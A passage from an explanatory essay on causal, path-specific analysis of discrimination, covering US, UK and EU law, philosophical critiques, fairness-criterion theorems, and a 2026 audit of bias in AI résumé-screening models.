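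This distinction is harder to apply to software. A developer may train twenty models, compare their effects on each group and choose the one with the smallest gap before anyone uses it to make a decision. That looks like designing a fair test, but the developer has seen results by race, and some lawyers would say the developer chose the model because of them. *Ricci* concerned people who had sat an exam and expected promotion, so it doesn't clearly forbid the developer's choice.

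### Proportionate means in the UK and EU

In the UK, a practice that disadvantages a group is indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the UK Supreme Court quotes similar wording from an EU directive, which requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary".

Mr Homer worked for the police, who began requiring a law degree to reach the top grade. He would have reached retirement age before he could finish one. Employment Cases Update's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) explains that a real business need can be a legitimate aim, but the employer must also show that the criterion is appropriate and reasonably necessary. The tribunal should compare the impact on the disadvantaged group with the importance of the aim.

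The UK test is more explicitly a balancing test than the US one. Suppose the accounting firm proves that its strength test saves two sick days a year for each accountant, and nobody can think of another way to save them. A UK tribunal could decide that two days don't justify excluding so many women. A US court might reach the same result by holding that strength isn't a business necessity for accountants, but the three steps don't expressly require it to weigh the benefit against the harm.

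UK courts also consider alternatives when deciding whether the practice is necessary. The burden of proof stays with the employer, although Hale says that claimants should challenge an employer's assertion that it could do nothing else. Mr Naeem lost on this point. His tribunal found that chaplains needed at most six years to become fully competent, while the pay scale originally took 17 years to climb. But the Prison Service was already shortening the scale, and the tribunal accepted that the Prison Service needed an orderly transition. An appeal tribunal suggested faster remedies, such as backdating Mr Naeem's service. The Supreme Court held that the parties should have explored these questions of fact at the original hearing.

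Legal protection also depends on the attribute and the setting. A table by Regoli and colleagues shows that EU directives cover race in employment, healthcare, education and access to goods and services. They cover sex in employment and access to goods and services, but religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. The directives could therefore cover a path from age to a job but not one from age to a loan, though national law may go further.

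### What US agencies have stopped enforcing

Under the damages provision in OpenJurist's *Title 42*, US workers can recover compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Disparate impact also has a limited role in constitutional law. Justia's summary of *Washington v. Davis* (1976) describes a test that four times as many Black applicants as white applicants failed. The Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to apply Title VII's standards to the constitutional claim, and that a disparity alone does not make a government's test unconstitutional.

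On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending cases that relied only on disparate impact.

None of this repealed the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, because an executive order can't repeal an Act of Congress. A worker still has to file a complaint with the commission before suing a private employer, but she can go to court once it gives her notice of her right to sue. Many states also have their own disparate-impact laws. But she loses a federal investigator who can demand the employer's records, which matters most in the third step, where she needs to know how the employer's system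 works.

In some other fields, much or all of the protection against disparate impact comes from agency regulations, so agencies have more power to remove it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court has read the statute itself to forbid only intentional discrimination, and the rules on disparate impact came from regulations. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on disparate impact in December 2025. For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from the rules that Fagan discusses. Any assessment of a lender therefore depends on the current regulation as well as the statute.

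### Matching paths to legal questions

The table pairs the usual labels with the questions courts ask. "Impact" means disparate impact or indirect discrimination, and "treatment" means disparate treatment or direct discrimination.

| What the analyst finds | Usual label | What a court needs to know | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct effect, such as half credit for women | Treatment | Did the employer intentionally treat her worse because of her sex? | Usually, but not if the effect comes from a neutral practice missing from the graph |
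| A path through a criterion that sex helps to define, such as pension age in *James* | Impact | Would the outcome have been different if only the person's sex had changed? | No, this can be treatment |
| A path through a proxy, such as marking down a combination of scores and volunteering | Impact | Did the decision-maker choose the proxy in order to exclude a group? | No, if the court finds that purpose |
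| A path through a relevant mediator, such as strength for builders | None, because the path is legitimate | Is the practice necessary for the job, and is there a less discriminatory alternative? In the UK and EU, is it proportionate? | Not always, since the employer can still lose on impact |
| A path through career gaps that other people caused | Impact | Does the employer's use of the gaps disadvantage women, and can the employer justify it? | Yes, whoever caused the gaps |
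| An association with race but no effect of race, as with the welding certificate | None | Does the requirement cause a disparity, and can the employer justify it? | No, this can be impact |

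## Testing the sorting against the decisions it would produce

A company that sorts causal paths into legitimate and illegitimate ones can have a good reason for each choice and still find that the sorting requires decisions nobody would accept, so those decisions are worth working out in advance. Lily Hu thinks this check also shows that the causal analysis contributed little to deciding what counts as discrimination.

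### Choosing Jamal's white counterpart

In the second part of *Disparate Causes*, published by Phenomenal World, Hu imagines an employer considering Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona, a mostly Black high school. Suppose everyone agrees that the school is hostile to its Black students and that the path from race through this hostility to grades is unfair. The employer should then treat Jamal as it would treat his white counterpart, Greg. Hu describes three candidates:

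| Greg's school | Correction to Jamal's grades | Greg's average |
|---|---|---|
| Pomona | None | 3.7 |
| Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | The national gap between Black and white students | 3.82 |
| Pomona | The gap between Black and white students at Pomona | 3.9 |

If the employer calls back only students with an average of at least 3.85, it rejects Jamal. It would also reject the Gregs with 3.7 and 3.82, so Jamal has a complaint only when compared with the Greg with 3.9, whom it would call back. Hu argues that causal facts can't settle which comparison is fair, since each gap is as real as the others.

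This is a little too quick, because the gaps are differences between averages, not effects of race. Some of the gap at Pomona may come from differences in family income unrelated to how the school treats anyone. Researchers could measure how much the hostility at the school lowers grades, and so rule out some of the numbers, but that wouldn't settle which school Greg should attend. He should be at Pomona too if the complaint is about how Pomona treats Black students, but probably at Diamond Ranch if it is about the housing segregation that put Jamal at Pomona. The employer has to decide which injustice it is correcting before it can look for the right number.

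Mossé and colleagues use the term "intervention identification problem" for the general difficulty of choosing which traits should change along with the attribute. The problem is worse for an auditor who wants to clear an employer, because one morally relevant comparison may be enough to reveal discrimination, but the auditor would have to check all of them to rule it out.

Some researchers have built an adjusted counterpart into their tests. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri adjust the comparison group for the effects of the protected attribute, an approach they call "fairness given the difference". For reasons they take from Kohler-Hausmann, they think it is a mistake to look for people in each group who resemble the complainant, which is the usual way to test a complaint against a dataset. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) recommends the same kind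 of adjusted comparison for future cases about algorithms. Such a test would compare Jamal with students like Greg, so someone would still have to choose Greg's grades.

### The charge of circularity

Hu's broader objection is that we judge the sorting by its results. Once the employer has sorted the paths, corrected the grades and looked at who gets a callback, the sorting seems right only because the results match the moral views we already held. If they don't match, we change the sorting until they do. We rely on our moral views about the results either way, so Hu asks what the causal reasoning adds.

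Hu's example is Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students. People can judge whether this is acceptable by thinking about what elite public schools are for and how much racial balance in them matters. Hu thinks translating the judgement into a causal graph doesn't improve it.

Changing a principle because it gives the wrong result is, however, a normal part of moral reasoning. Someone who believes in keeping promises may add an exception for cases where keeping one would lead to a death. The philosopher John Rawls called the state in which principles and judgements about cases fit together "reflective equilibrium". The process still constrains people's judgements, because a principle adopted for one case also applies to others. Suppose the construction company decides that career gaps shouldn't count against women who apply as builders,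 because other firms' discrimination caused some of the gaps. It then has to say the same about women who apply as site managers, or explain why they are different.

This reply fails if the company re-sorts the paths for every decision. The sorting would then never require the company to do anything it didn't already want to do, and Hu's objection would be correct.

The objection is also more convincing about judging an outcome than about changing it. Hu writes that the health Black Americans "would have had" in some counterfactual world is irrelevant to whether the present gap is unjust, and even more irrelevant to what could remedy it. The claim about injustice is plausible, but the one about remedies is not. In the earlier example of patients with high blood pressure, treating Black patients like white patients with the same medical needs would have removed 8 of the 11 points of disparity.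 A hospital would want to know that before deciding whether to retrain its doctors or spend the money on something else. Hu does accept that causal thinking can inform judgements about what to do, and that drawing a causal graph may help public debate.

### A word that describes and condemns

Kohler-Hausmann has a different reason for thinking that a moral theory has to come first. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished "thin" ethical concepts such as *bad*, which only evaluate an act, from "thick" ones such as *brutality*, which also describe it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick concept, and that calling a decision discriminatory means that it wrongly relies on or reinforces the social meaning of a category such as race. Anti-discrimination laws don't forbid every mean or irrational decision, so "discrimination" can't just mean a bad decision. It also can't just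 mean a decision that depends on a category, since parents treat children differently from adults and hardly anyone objects.

Suppose a white driver is caught speeding and gets no ticket, but would have got one if he had been Black. Kohler-Hausmann points out that this counterfactual establishes discrimination only once we add that the police ought to treat Black and white drivers alike. It also leaves open whether the police should ticket everyone caught speeding or let everyone off.

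The argument shows that a measured effect isn't enough to justify the word "discrimination," but it doesn't rule out measuring the effect first. Brutality is a thick concept too, but we can find out whether a police officer broke a man's arm before we decide whether the officer was brutal. If the officer never touched him, that accusation fails. A moral view may influence what an investigator looks for, as when experimenters decide to match the credentials on two résumés, but it doesn't determine what the investigator finds.

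Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "because of race" gives a *constitutive* explanation rather than referring to an ordinary cause. For example, a wine glass struck with a spoon may break because it is fragile. Its fragility is a fact about how the glass is made, not an event like the blow, and it explains why the blow broke the glass. Similarly, if a driver escapes a ticket because he is white, the explanation is that being white in the United States includes a presumption that one isn't a criminal.

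Mossé and colleagues reply that explanations like this still answer causal questions. Their example is a girl called Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether her parents would let her watch it if she were an adult, and also whether they would if childhood came with different rules. For the driver, the second question is whether he would have got a ticket if being white carried no presumption of innocence. This seems a fair reply to the claim that the explanation isn't causal. But it doesn't address the moral part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because we can't tell from either answer whether the police should withdraw the presumption from white drivers or extend it to everyone.

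### Assumptions that people can challenge

Another defence of causal models is that they make assumptions explicit. Mossé and colleagues argue that once researchers precisely state the assumptions behind résumé experiments, other people can object to them on moral or factual grounds, and that an objection to one model isn't an objection to causal models in general. They don't claim to have justified those assumptions.

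In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu describes how this can go wrong in court. Two experts measure the effect of race on sentencing. One compares only defendants with the same history of parole violations, arguing that this history is independent of race. The other replies that race affects who has violated parole, so the comparison distorts the estimate. Hu thinks they are really disagreeing about race, although the court sees a technical argument about statistics.

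A causal graph would help the judge here by showing that the second expert treats parole history as a mediator and the first doesn't. That part of the dispute is factual. But even if both experts drew the same arrow, the first could still say that defendants with the same history deserve the same sentence. The graph can't represent the reason for that view, so the expert would have to state it separately.

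Hu's other example is a dispute over whether researchers can use police records to measure the effect of race on the use of force. If police stop Black people for more trivial reasons, the recorded stops of Black and white people aren't comparable. Some researchers answered that other differences between the stops might offset this bias, in which case the standard methods would still work. Hu rightly treats this answer as a view about how race operates in policing, but better records of who gets stopped and why could also show it to be false.

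Hu doesn't want critics of the police to give up on statistics. Hu writes that statistical methods "can never be sources of normative innovation", but they can add detail to a picture of society that people have already sketched. That detail can matter a great deal. At Berkeley, the figures for each department changed the verdict on the admissions committees without anyone having to change their moral views.

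### Ruling out discrimination

*How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) gives causal facts a fixed role in the moral argument. It starts from *counterfactual fairness*, a criterion Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group.

This is too strict as a definition of fairness. Suppose a company needs a Spanish speaker and gives its applicants a language test. Simon, who isn't Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails. He would probably have passed if he had been Hispanic, but the test doesn't seem unfair to him. Loi and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. On their account, a process can wrongfully discriminate against a person only if belonging to a different socially salient group would have changed their chance of getting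 the same treatment, but meeting this condition isn't enough to make the process discriminatory.

The paper compares two cases. In the first, a company introduces machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. The second is set in an imaginary country called Aetastopia, where age is the only thing that affects whether a released prisoner reoffends. An algorithm there grants parole by age, and because male and female prisoners differ in age, it releases them at different rates.

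Suppose the gap is 30 percentage points in both cases. A woman who is too short for the machine would probably have been taller if she were a man, so her sex affected whether she kept her job. In Aetastopia, a woman's sex made no difference because she would have been the same age if she were a man. Loi and colleagues conclude that only the company discriminates. The company may still be justified overall, for example if new safety rules require the machines and no others are available.

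This partly answers Hu's question about what causal reasoning adds. Two identical gaps get different verdicts, and we need to know what sex affects to tell them apart. The counterpart problem also disappears in Aetastopia. Jamal's counterparts are hard to choose among because race may have affected his grades in several ways, but if sex affects nothing the algorithm uses, every male counterpart gets the same decision.

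The condition doesn't fit the law, though. The earlier welding certificate example has the same structure as Aetastopia, because race had no effect on who held a certificate. Loi and colleagues would call the result "mere disparate impact", while accepting that it may be unfair for other reasons. A UK court could call it indirect discrimination.

The condition also raises a moral difficulty in the earlier case of the manager who fires a woman because she is a woman, when a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for giving away trade secrets. She would have lost her job even if she were a man, so the condition seems to imply that nobody wrongfully discriminated against her. The right reply is probably that the first manager's decision was itself a way of treating her, and that this decision did depend on her sex. But then the result of the test depends on which event one counts as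 the treatment.

### A reasonable sorting that leads to a lottery

The most surprising evidence about what a sorting can require comes from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They imagine a college that knows only each applicant's race and test score:

```
race ───> opportunities ───> preparation ───> test score ───> admission
                │                                  ^
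                └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

Race affects people's educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared they are for college and how well they do on the test. The college's sorting of these paths looks sensible. It accepts the path through preparation and rejects the direct path from opportunities to the score, because the direct path may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test.

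The college then adopts a standard criterion of path-specific fairness. Among applicants of a given race with a given score, the share it admits must stay the same if their race changes along the rejected path:

```
E[D with race changed along the rejected path | race, score] = E[D | race, score]
```

D is 1 if the college admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the college can satisfy this requirement only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

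Suppose white applicants with top scores have the best chance of admission, at 90 per cent. If their race had been different along the rejected path, some would have had slightly lower scores and some much lower ones. The criterion requires these Black counterparts to have an average chance of 90 per cent. Since no one has a higher chance than that, each of them must have exactly 90 per cent. If the counterparts include every possible score, then every Black applicant has a 90 per cent chance. Every white applicant has counterparts among these Black applicants, so every white applicant must also have a 90 per cent chance. The criterion therefore requires everyone to have the same chance, which would be 25 per cent at a college with places for a quarter of its applicants.

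In this argument, the college sees the counterparts as members of the other race. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' first illustration of the criterion, the college still sees the applicant's actual race, and only the score changes. In that version, the same reasoning implies that applicants of the same race have equal chances of admission, but it allows those chances to differ between races. The college has to ignore the test in both versions.

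The proof requires that the criterion compare applicants on everything the college knows about them, and that an applicant with any score have some chance of any other score in the counterfactual. If the college also knows something that race doesn't affect along the rejected path, it may use that. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of age, which would lead the college to admit people by age alone. A college that could measure preparation directly, without relying on the test, could do better and still satisfy the criterion by admitting the best-prepared applicants, because the rejected path doesn't change anyone's preparation.

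The second condition fails if the rejected path lowers every Black applicant's score by the same amount, say 40 points. Each applicant then has only one counterpart, and the college can satisfy the criterion with cut-offs 40 points apart. Some researchers assume that people would keep their rank within their group, which has a similar effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues think that uniform effects like this are unusual, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. The criterion may therefore require either a lottery or a pair of ordinary cut-offs, depending on what is assumed about counterfactual scores, which can't be observed.

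Few people who objected to the effect of coaching on test scores would have guessed that this committed them to a lottery. That counts against the idea that a sorting merely restates the moral views people put into it. Someone who dislikes the lottery also doesn't have to call the rejected path fair. The college could look for a better measure of preparation, or apply the criterion to broader averages, as Nabi and Shpitser do, which this theorem doesn't cover.

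### Worse for every stated aim

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a theorem that covers many policies besides lotteries. Suppose several people want the college to admit students who will graduate and to have a diverse student body, but they disagree about how much diversity matters. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could replace it with another that they all prefer. Under the theorem, policies that satisfy path-specific fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated.

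It assumes that these people agree about which applicants are worth admitting and about how to rank applicants of the same race. Applicants' value to the college must also vary smoothly, without large groups of exact ties. The criterion must compare applicants within a finite number of categories, at least two of which contain people of every race. "Almost always" is used in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but depend on coincidences so exact that a small change in the applicants would normally remove them.

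The last assumption helps explain the result. The best policies for these aims set one cut-off for each race. With two races, the number of places and the fairness condition in one category are generally enough to determine both cut-offs, so the condition in a second category will hold only by chance.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found a policy that would produce more graduates than the lottery and admit more students from the disadvantaged group. Three other causal criteria, which concern what would happen to applicants if the college admitted them, also led to policies that were worse than an available alternative on both measures.

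A smaller invented example shows where the improvement comes from. A college has 250 places, 600 white applicants and 400 Black applicants. Half of the white applicants and 40 per cent of the Black applicants have high scores. If admitted, 90 per cent of high scorers and 50 per cent of low scorers would graduate.

| Policy | Black students admitted | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 100 | 171 |
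| Lottery among high scorers | 87 | 225 |
| High scorers only, with 120 places reserved for Black applicants | 120 | 225 |

The third policy is better than the full lottery for both aims, but it uses race directly, which US universities generally haven't been able to do since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions. The second policy ignores race and produces more graduates than the full lottery, but it admits fewer Black students. If the college can't reserve places, people who care mainly about graduation and people who care mainly about diversity may disagree about whether the lottery is worse than the second policy.

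The theorem also applies only to people who judge a policy by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong for a biased test to decide a person's future might want to avoid that even if fewer students graduate. Courts likewise exclude confessions that the police obtained by force, even though some guilty people go free. But this defence is harder to make when the fairness criterion leaves fewer places for the group it was supposed to protect, because its supporters would need a reason that doesn't depend on benefiting that group.

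### Starting from the outcomes

Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest dropping the fairness constraint and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences. In their example, the value of admitting someone is

```
chance of graduating if admitted  +  λ, if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group
```

λ represents how much the college values diversity. It is 0.25 in the simulation, so the college would prefer a disadvantaged applicant with a 60 per cent chance of graduating to one who is not disadvantaged and has an 84 per cent chance. The college still needs causal reasoning to predict who would graduate, but it has to choose λ instead of deciding which paths are fair. That choice is also a moral judgement, and Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what people prefer is difficult.

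Hu's essay ends with a similar proposal, to start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure would produce. This works fairly well for Stuyvesant, where the complaint is about the makeup of the school, but less well for individual complaints. A company can hire plenty of women and still turn away mothers of young children, as Martin Marietta did in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*.

In their paper on the accuracy lost by removing the effect along each path, Plečko and Bareinboim cite the theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues and also conclude that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension. In one hypothetical example, a US government team trains a tool on 2018 census data to set salaries for new employees. Removing the indirect effect of sex, which runs through education, work, and marital and family status, reduces accuracy more than removing the direct effect does. Removing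 the direct effect narrows the pay gap most per unit of accuracy lost, so the team removes only that effect.

These losses in accuracy are measured against what people actually earned, so if employers underpaid women in 2018, a tool that corrects for this will look less accurate. The team's choice also lets marital status continue to lower some women's salaries, and the accuracy lost by removing that effect is not evidence that the effect is fair.

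## Reaching and reporting a verdict

In the construction example where the path effects add up to the total gap, the firm hires 54 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women. The strength test accounts for 12 of the 23 percentage points, work history for 6, and a flat penalty for being a woman for 5. People who agree on all these figures can still judge the unfair part of the gap to be anywhere from 5 to 23 points.

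### Four verdicts on the same firm

| Paths judged unfair | Unfair effect | Women's hiring rate without it | A reason for this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 5 points | 36% | Builders need strength and experience, however they came by them |
| Direct and work history | 11 points | 42% | Women shouldn't pay for gaps that come from child care or other firms' discrimination |
| Direct and strength test | 17 points | 48% | Experience matters, but the test's weights have handles made for large hands |
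| All three | 23 points | 54% | The work needs neither this test nor an unbroken history |

Other verdicts fall between these. Someone who objects only to the career gaps caused by other firms' discrimination would count 2 of the 6 points for work history and reach 7. Someone who accepts work history but blames the handles for half of the test's effect would reach 11. That is the same figure as in the second row of the table, but the remedy would be new weights, not a new policy on career gaps.

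All four sortings count the flat penalty as discrimination, so their defenders agree that the firm discriminates. They disagree about how much it discriminates and what it should change. If 1,000 women apply, dropping the penalty gets 50 more of them hired, while removing all three effects gets 230 more hired. The accounting firm is a harder case because its whole effect, ten points, runs through the strength test. Whether it discriminates therefore depends on how that one path is sorted. An auditor who works out the verdict under each seriously defended sorting will learn early how much it depends on that choice.

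### How large an effect has to be

The 5-point penalty is unfair on every sorting, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on the yardstick.

The penalty equals but doesn't exceed the 5-point threshold that Zhang and colleagues give as an example, so the firm passes their test. They attribute the figure to British legislation, but the definition of discrimination in the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* contains no percentage. For a requirement that applies to both sexes, the test is whether the proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. The Act sets no minimum for treating a woman less favourably on the ground of her sex, so it doesn't support a 5-point allowance for a direct effect.

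Nabi and Shpitser measure the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The ratio was 1.3 in their ordinary model, and they constrained it to between 0.95 and 1.05. This lowered the model's accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent when race was left out. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy fairly little, but that doesn't explain why a ratio of 1.05 is tolerable and 1.10 isn't.

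Under the *four-fifths rule*, a hiring rate for one group below 80 per cent of another group's rate suggests possible discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser point out that it is a guideline and not a legal test. Here is the penalty measured in all three ways:

| Yardstick | Calculation for the penalty | Too large? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference above 5 points | 36 − 31 = 5 | No |
| Odds ratio outside 0.95 to 1.05 | (36 ÷ 64) ÷ (31 ÷ 69) = 1.25 | Yes |
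| Ratio of hiring rates below 80 per cent | 31 ÷ 36 = 86% | No |

The same percentage-point difference also produces different ratios at different hiring rates. At a firm that hires 10% of men, a 5-percentage-point penalty halves a woman's chance of being hired.

People usually apply the four-fifths rule to the whole gap, without separating the paths that produce it. The construction firm fails the rule because it hires 31 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men, a ratio of only 57 per cent. If the firm removed the penalty and stopped counting career gaps, women's hiring rate would rise to 42 per cent, which is 78 per cent of the men's rate. The firm would still fail, even though someone who holds the second view in the table would now consider it fair. A firm that hired 54 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women purely because it penalised women would pass, with a ratio of 91 per cent.

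The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which the government is now abandoning. NT Lakis, a law firm, reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII. The federal personnel office removed them from its own rules on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, but shouldn't present 80 per cent as a threshold that federal agencies endorse.

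None of these yardsticks accounts for chance. Suppose an auditor sends the firm matched applications under men's and women's names, and it accepts 36 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women. With 100 applications for each sex, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points, so the true penalty could be as large as 18 points or could be zero. With 1,000 each, the margin is about 4 points and the auditor can rule out a penalty of zero. With 100,000 each, even a half-point penalty would be statistically significant. So a small firm can discriminate heavily without anyone being able to show it, and in a very large data set, effects that hardly matter will be statistically significant.

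### An audit of AI résumé screeners

*PopResume*, from March 2026, is an audit that uses 60,884 invented résumés for nurses, school teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Sex and race are meant to correlate with other traits in these résumés as they do in the US population. *PopResume* takes the sex, race, age, state and education of people aged 18 to 44 from a census survey, predicts each person's years of experience from a long-running household study, and draws names from official records. A fixed set of rules then turns each profile into a résumé.

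AI models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for the job. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and the same Gemini model read them as images, with and without a photo of the applicant. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and were already ageing at the time of the audit, so the results may not hold for the ones employers buy now.

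Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models for each format make 120 cases. In each, the audit separates the direct effect from the effect through qualifications, meaning education and years of experience, and the effect through proxies, meaning name and home state. It treats only the path through qualifications as legitimate. It reports five patterns, and a case can fit more than one:

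| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé has no photo and states neither sex nor race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that oppose each other and leave no detectable total | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications, but no detectable direct effect or effect through proxies | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies, but no detectable direct effect or effect through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
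| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

An effect counts here if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, however small the effect is. In 32 of the 49 cases, the direct effect is smaller than one point out of 100. The smallest, the effect of race on InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, is 0.03 points. Of the 26 direct effects of sex among the 49, 15 favour men and 11 favour women.

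A small effect on scores can greatly change people's chances. If applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, taking one point from every woman pushes 1 per cent of women below a given cut-off. If the scores are spread evenly from 80 to 90, it pushes 10 per cent below a cut-off in that range. *PopResume* reports effects on scores, not on who would get an interview, so we can't tell from its figures how much harm the models would do.

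### Direct effects without any mention of sex

The 49 direct effects are puzzling because a direct effect bypasses every mediator, and only the mediators (name, state, education and experience) could indicate to a model reading the résumé that the applicant is a woman. For a given job, the rules generated each résumé from the mediators and the applicant's age, and the remaining details did not depend on sex or race.

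*PopResume* explains that the models infer sex or race from details such as names and use that inference. But the effect of an inference from a name passes through the name, so it belongs to the path through proxies. If the analysis had used all four mediators in full detail, the direct effect in these 80 cases should have been zero.

Chance can't explain 49 cases, since it would produce an effect in only about 4 of 80. A likelier explanation is that the audit replaced each first name with broad categories to make its estimates more stable. For example, a name counts as female-typical if more than 75 per cent of people with it are women. The audit also grouped surnames by race, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three.

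This can create a direct effect. Suppose the female-typical group contains only two names, Emily and Robin, and a model gives every Emily 70 points and every Robin 72, regardless of anything else.

| Name | Women | Men | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 1,000 | 0 | 70 |
| Robin | 800 | 200 | 72 |

Among people with female-typical names, women average 70.9 points and men average 72, because all the men are called Robin. An analyst who sees only the name's group, and not the name itself, will find that the men score 1.1 points more and report a direct effect of sex, although the model's scores depended only on the name.

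Mislabelling an effect that comes from names doesn't change the verdict much, because the audit treats the direct path and the path through proxies as equally illegitimate. Mislabelling matters more for education, because the audit puts associate's and bachelor's degrees in one group. If a model prefers bachelor's degrees, and women in that group are more likely than men to have one, part of the effect through education, which the audit treats as legitimate, will appear as a direct effect.

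*PopResume* doesn't show how many of the 49 cases arose in this way. It does suggest a useful check, which is to build a scoring system with a known bias through one mediator and see whether the method finds the bias there. A system that used only first names would be a good first test. If the method reported a direct effect of sex for that system, the method would be wrong.

The results with photos are easier to believe, because a photo shows a person's sex and isn't among the mediators. Adding photos made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. InternVL2 gave male construction labourers a direct advantage of 0.14 points without photos and 7.36 points with them. The photos were computer-generated and may have differed in hairstyle or glasses, but an increase that large would be a good reason for an employer to leave photos out.

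### When opposing effects cancel

In six cases, the direct and indirect effects of sex or race pull in opposite directions and leave a total that the audit can't distinguish from zero. Positive numbers favour men or white applicants:

| Occupation, attribute and model | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labourers, sex, Mistral | −2.43 | +2.43 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
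| Teachers, sex, Gemini (image) | +2.45 | −2.14 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| Nurses, sex, Qwen | −0.37 | +0.20 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Software developers, sex, GPT-4o mini | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 | −0.03 |
| Construction labourers, race, Qwen | −0.24 | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| Nurses, race, Llama | −0.39 | +0.35 | +0.12 | +0.08 |

For Mistral and construction labourers, the direct effect was 2.4 points in favour of women, and the effect through name and state was equally large in favour of men. These two numbers are much weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem, because a method that cannot reliably separate the effect of sex from that of first name would produce the same pattern. The separate effects have to add up to the total, so if the method overstates one, it will understate another. Adding the direct effect to the effect through proxies avoids most of this problem, and here the sum is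 zero.

GPT-4o mini's scores for software developers are a better example of real cancellation. Men's education and experience raise their scores by 1.6 points. The direct effect and the effect through proxies together raise women's scores by about the same amount. Under the audit's classification, men have grounds for complaint because the model cancels an advantage they earned. Someone who thinks men have longer experience because of earlier discrimination might call the increase in women's scores a fair correction.

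Whether cancellation excuses an employer depends on who bears each effect. Suppose the construction firm lowers every woman's chance of a job by 5 points and raises the chance of anyone who has taken a certain training course by 10. Half of the women have taken it and none of the men have. The average effect on women is zero, but the women who haven't taken the course are 5 points worse off, and the other women's gains don't help them. A court would probably agree, since the employer in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* lost even though it favoured women overall.

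The women who took the course are 5 points ahead of the men. If the course makes people better builders, these women have a complaint too, because a man who had taken it would be 10 points ahead. If the course has nothing to do with building and the firm rewards it only to bring in more women, these women have lost nothing, and the men may object instead.

Two effects that cancel out are a good excuse only when both are unfair and the same people bear both in equal amounts. Averages can't show this, so an auditor has to report the effects separately and then look at individual applicants.

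### Who should sort the paths

*PopResume* says that its division of the mediators "reflects one plausible operationalization" and that other divisions may suit other settings. For example, it counts education as a qualification in all five occupations, including construction labouring, where a diploma requirement could be as hard to defend as Duke Power's was. When GPT-4o mini scored construction labourers, white applicants gained 0.29 points through education and experience, and the audit lists this gain as a disparity due to legitimate qualifications. If most of the gain comes from education, many people would call it unfair. Conversely, an employer who needs someone to start on Monday could defend considering the applicant's home state.

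The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calls the choice of allowable paths "a subjective decision". It also warns that an assessment based on the wrong graph may certify an unfair model, and that nothing in the method will reveal the mistake. Compliance documents, it adds, rarely mention this uncertainty. An employer who chooses the paths and also writes the document has little reason to disclose the uncertainty.

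One alternative is to ask the public. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about information that an algorithm might use to predict criminal risk. They asked whether it would be fair to use each piece of information, and also what people thought of it in eight other respects:

- whether it is reliable
- whether it is relevant
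- whether it is private
- whether people choose it
- whether it causes reoffending
- whether using it could create a vicious circle
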